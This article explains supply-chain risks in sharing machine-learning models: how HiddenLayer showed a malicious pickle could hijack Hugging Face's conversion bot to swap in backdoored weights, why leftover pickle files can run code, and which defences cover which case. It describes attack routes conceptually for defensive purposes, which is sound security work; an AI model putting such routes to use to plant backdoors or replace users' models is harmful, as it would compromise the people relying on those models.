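Hugging Face's conversion service was meant to make models safer, but it had to open pickle files to convert them. In 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could exploit this. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, its researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot that sends converted files to repository owners for approval.

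An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to any repository that accepted the bot's requests. This could have let the attacker run code, view repositories and other data, and replace users' models. A replacement could have been a valid safetensors file with different weights. Opening it would have run no code, and the model's owner might have accepted it because it appeared to be a security improvement.

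The bot had sent so many requests that another would have looked routine. HiddenLayer demonstrated the attack, but its work is not evidence that anyone replaced a model this way.

Semgrep cites an older version of this problem, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. In his example, a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled. Reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor, just as inspecting an original PyTorch file would not reveal changes that a compromised converter might make to the weights afterwards.

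PyTorch has since made this kind of attack harder by making weights-only loading the default. A converter that keeps this default will reject a pickle that calls a forbidden function. That mode has had flaws, so a conversion service should also open each file in an isolated environment without access to credentials. A malicious file that took over that environment would then be unable to steal passwords or change other repositories.

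Converting a model to safetensors normally copies the weights without changing them, so owners can check the conversion by using software to load both versions and compare every number. This is much easier than searching for a backdoor, because any unexplained difference is a reason to reject the new file. The owner still has to open the old file safely, and a match does not show that the original weights were harmless.

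### The pickle left beside the new file

Owners often keep the old pickle file after conversion, and it can still run code if some program opens it. Transformers loads the safetensors file when both are present, but other programs may not. An old script may load the pickle by name, or a user may click on the wrong file. Transformers can also fall back on a pickle if it finds no safetensors file. A user can prevent this with a setting that makes it accept only safetensors and otherwise stop with an error.

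An old pickle may well be harmless, especially if the original developer made it. The danger grows if someone else gains write access to the repository, because they could replace a file the owner no longer uses or checks. The security firm JFrog scanned Hugging Face for known exploits and flagged around 100 models, 95% of which used PyTorch. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell. Some may have been security researchers' experiments, but they would still have been dangerous to open.

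The two copies can also differ without any attack. If the owner updates the safetensors file but not the pickle, two people who download the "same" model may get different weights. Deleting the pickle solves both problems but breaks software that still needs it. A compromise is to move the pickle to a separate, clearly labelled repository, where people are unlikely to load it by accident.

Kellas and colleagues list two other old formats, TorchScript (also from PyTorch) and HDF5, among those that permit executable metadata or let a file call functions during loading. A user who wants the protection of safetensors should therefore download only the safetensors weights and the supporting files that the model needs.

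### Which protection covers each case

| Problem | Curation | Provenance | Safe format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Can remove poisoned data before training, but cannot prevent later edits to the weights | Can reveal a changed copy of a known release, but not a backdoor in the original | No protection |
| Malicious code, configuration or template | No protection | Can reveal changes if the signature covers every file, but not harmful content from the original publisher | No protection |
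| Compromised conversion | No protection | Can link the new file to the original so that someone can compare them | Makes the new file safe to open, but does not protect the converter or show that the weights are right |
| Old pickle beside the new file | No protection | Can reveal a replaced pickle, but not one that was malicious from the start | Works only if the user's software opens the safetensors file instead |
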